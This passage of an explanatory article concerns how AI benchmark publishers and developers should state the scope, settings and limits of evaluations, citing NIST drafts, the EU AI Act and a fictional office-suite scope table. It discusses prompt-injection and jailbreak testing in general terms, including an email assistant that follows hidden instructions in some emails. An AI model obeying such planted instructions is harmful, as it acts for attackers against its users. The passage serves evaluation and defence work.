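The two groups include different developers, which could account for some of the change. But Reuel and colleagues compared successive models from the same company and found declines at Meta, Google and Anthropic. Meta reported bias evaluations in detail for models up to Llama 2 but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent one. The decline wasn't steady, since the overall average rose from 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.66 in the third.

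The researchers interviewed ten people from companies and non-profit developers to find out why developers report some evaluations and not others. One, from a company, said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." Another said that the environment had become "a touchy subject", so companies reported nothing about it. Sensitive content got more attention, partly because companies fear for their reputations. Ten interviews can't show how common these motives are, but they give reason to doubt that a missing score means there was nothing to report.

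Outsiders can test a model for bias by sending it prompts, but they can't find out how much electricity its training used or what the developer paid its data workers. A suite builder who omits those measures should say that some developers withheld the figures, and name the developers that supplied them.

Reuel and colleagues measured only whether a report described an evaluation, not the evaluation's quality. They disclose that some members of the coalition behind the study had also contributed to models or evaluations in it. Their seven dimensions don't include resistance to jailbreaks or prompt injection, and the researchers left out joint safety evaluations with bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, so the study can't show how often developers report attack tests.

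### Forms for describing a test

Eval Factsheets, from Bordes and colleagues at Meta, is a questionnaire about the evaluation itself. It has 27 questions, some mandatory and some recommended, in five sections:

- Context: who created the evaluation, when and for what purpose.
- Scope: which abilities and properties it measures, and whether the model receives text, images or something else.
- Structure: where the test items and reference answers came from, how many there are, and whether they change over time.
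- Method: who or what judges the replies, and what access to the model the evaluator needs.
- Alignment: how reliable, valid and robust the evaluation is, including whether models may have trained on its items.

If an evaluator filled in such a form for a jailbreak test, a buyer could see whether a person or a model judged the replies, and whether the attacks stay the same each year. The buyer could also see a conflict of interest if a developer had written the test that its own model leads. The framework is descriptive, however, so an evaluator can complete every field truthfully for a very weak test, such as one that uses the same twenty attacks from 2023 every year.

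US government guidance concentrates on capabilities. NIST released its draft guide to automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31. The announcement still calls it an initial public draft. The guide's three parts cover setting objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The introduction mentions robustness only as an example of other properties to which many of the practices also apply. The Princeton group urged NIST to broaden the guide's scope in the final version.

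The centre that wrote the draft has since become NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces the centre's next draft guide, which is about uplift. Uplift usually means how much more people can do with an AI system than without it. Comments on that draft are open until February 22.

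A companion document, AI 800-3, separates two quantities that most score tables combine. Benchmark accuracy is the model's accuracy on the questions in the test, while generalised accuracy is its accuracy on the wider set of questions that the test represents. ExecutiveGov reports NIST's warning that the two may differ and need different calculations. Suppose a model always solves the same 160 of 200 questions. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%. If the questions are a random sample, its generalised accuracy is also about 80%, but with a margin of error of 5.5 percentage points. A model that scored 83% would be better on those 200 questions but might not be better on the next 200. NIST demonstrated its method for estimating this uncertainty on 22 leading models and three benchmarks.

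International guidance leaves out even more of what a buyer needs. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the first best-practice document from NAAIMES, whose members include institutes from the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. The document doesn't cover adversarial probing, evaluating agents, building new evaluations or interpreting results, so it gives evaluators no guidance on whether a score justifies the word "secure". For evaluating agents, NAAIMES recommends other guides, including NIST's draft and the Princeton framework.

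### What 210 safety benchmarks leave unstated

Safety benchmarks should be the most explicit about their limits, since readers may treat a good score as permission to release a model. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them. Most (170, or 81%) tested predefined risks with predetermined triggers, such as jailbreaks in fixed prompts. Another 33 searched for new examples of risks researchers already understood, and only two looked for risks nobody had anticipated.

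The first recommendation from Yu and colleagues is a limitations section that lists the risks a benchmark covers, the risks it excludes and what it assumes about the model's use. For example, the builder of a single-message jailbreak test should state that the test excludes manipulation over a whole conversation. Yu and colleagues count 72 benchmarks (34%) that met this standard. It is not entirely clear from their wording whether a benchmark could qualify by listing only the risks it tests, so the share that lists omissions could be lower.

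The researchers' ten recommendations, which come with a checklist for benchmark builders, also cover how to express scores. They found that 166 benchmarks (79%) relied mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates, which count a rude reply and usable instructions for making a weapon as one failure each. Only 36 distinguished levels of harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

Yu and colleagues also want builders to call a result an "observed frequency" instead of a probability, and to combine it with an estimate of how often the situation occurs in real use. Suppose an email assistant follows hidden instructions in 2% of the emails that contain them. If a company receives a million emails a month and one in 1,000 contains hidden instructions, it can expect 20 successful attacks a month. Another company that receives as many emails, but with hidden instructions in only one in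 100,000, can expect one successful attack every five months.

This helps explain why one score can mean different things to two buyers, but the forecast could be badly wrong because attackers repeat what works, and a single success may lead to a thousand more attempts. The builder should publish the 2% figure and let each company try several attack frequencies.

### Run settings

A test's description should include its conditions because they can change the result as much as the choice of model can. Results from HELM, ShellBench and Anthropic's attack tests show this for the prompt, the software around the model and the environment it works in.

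DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), a French-language article on NIST's draft, stresses the need to document temperature and reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. It also gives the example of a limit of 500,000 weighted tokens for an agent's input and output. An agent that uses 20,000 of these tokens per step can take only 25 steps, so it will fail any task that needs 30, though it might solve the same task with a limit of 600,000. A reader who doesn't know the limit could wrongly conclude that the agent lacks the ability to do the task.

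If an index scores each model at its best setting, as Epoch AI's does, a shop that pays for the lowest reasoning effort will get a weaker assistant than the one scored. The publisher can avoid misleading the shop by printing the setting next to the score and, if the budget allows, adding a score at the default setting.

The description should also include a line on test contamination. DCOD mentions canary strings, unique sequences that a builder puts in the test files. If a model can reproduce the string, it has probably seen those files in training. A model may have seen the questions even if it can't reproduce the string, because someone could have copied them to another website without it.

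### What European law requires

The EU AI Act requires some disclosure. Article 15 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and begins to apply in December 2027. It requires a level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity appropriate to the system's purpose. The system must cope with errors and faults, and with outsiders who try to change its behaviour, including through inputs designed to make a model fail. The provider must state the accuracy level and metrics in the instructions for use, and Article 13 requires those instructions to include the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested.

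Neither article specifies a metric, a minimum score or a number of attempts for the attacker. An attacker with 100 attempts per goal can succeed far more often than one with a single attempt, and Article 15 doesn't specify which rate a provider should report. Some of this vagueness is justified because the same article covers job screening and medical devices, and the Act leaves technical detail to later standards. Until those standards specify which rate to report, two providers can meet the duty with figures that buyers can't compare.

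Article 55 applies to general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, meaning the most capable models, whose failures could affect society at large. Their developers must evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and must carry out and document adversarial testing. The article doesn't define the attacker's budget or a passing score, and it doesn't require developers to publish the tests they document. The testing is meant to find and reduce systemic risks, so a developer could test thoroughly whether a model helps with biological weapons without checking whether a stranger's email can make it forward an invoice.

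A shop's refund assistant would usually fall outside the high-risk category as well, so the shop can't count on either article for the prompt injection score it needs. It has to rely on what developers and suite maintainers choose to publish.

### A scope statement for a fictional suite

The Tarn Office Suite, an invented example, compares 30 models as assistants that answer questions about documents and handle email. Its publisher prints the following statement with the results.

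| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Average share of 500 office tasks solved over four runs; margin of error up to 4 points |
| Consistency | Share of the same tasks solved in all four runs |
| Abstention | 400 factual questions; +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining, −1 for a wrong answer; the prompt states this rule |
| Prompt injection | Share of 100 attack goals reached; margin of error up to 10 points |
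| Control for prompt injection | Share of 100 legitimate requests in emails that the assistant carries out |
| Omitted: typos | Scores closely followed accuracy in the last edition, with an average loss of 3 points; we will retest them in the next edition |
| Omitted: calibration | Many of the models don't provide token probabilities |
| Omitted: jailbreaks | We could afford only one kind of attacker; consult a specialist suite |
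| Omitted: languages other than English | We have no qualified graders |
| Attacker | An outsider who can email the user, adapts to the model's replies and has 50 attempts per goal, but can't see the hidden instructions |
| Settings | Default temperature and reasoning effort; 500,000 tokens per task; our own email software, with no extra filters |
| Test dates | 9 to 20 November 2026 |
| Next review | 17 May 2027, or sooner if someone publishes an attack that works on most of the models |
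| Claims the scores don't support | That a model is "secure" or "safe"; that it resists jailbreaks, expert human attackers or more than 50 attempts; that it will perform equally well in other software or languages |

Readers can judge how much to worry about an omission from the reason for it. A buyer can probably ignore the missing typo score, because accuracy stands in for it and the publisher gives the size of the loss. But nothing else in the suite predicts the missing jailbreak score, so a company whose assistant will talk to the public needs to find that score elsewhere before choosing a model.

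The review date is a compromise, because new attacks could make the prompt injection scores too optimistic within weeks, but testing 30 models monthly would cost six times as much as testing them every six months. If the publisher misses the review, it should leave the old scores visible but mark the column as out of date, so that nobody mistakes them for current ones.

Suppose one model solves 84% of the tasks on average and 71% of them in all four runs, and attackers reach 12 of the 100 goals. Its developer could truthfully announce that "in November 2026, attackers with 50 attempts per goal reached 12% of their goals in Tarn's email test". The margin of error is about six points, so the developer shouldn't claim that the model beats a rival that scored 15%. The scores also wouldn't justify calling the model either "reliable" or "secure".

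Most people who see the ranking won't open the full statement, so the publisher can put a short note directly under the headline score, where a screenshot is likely to include it: "This ranking orders models by accuracy on office tasks in English. Prompt injection was scored separately in November 2026. Jailbreaks were not tested."
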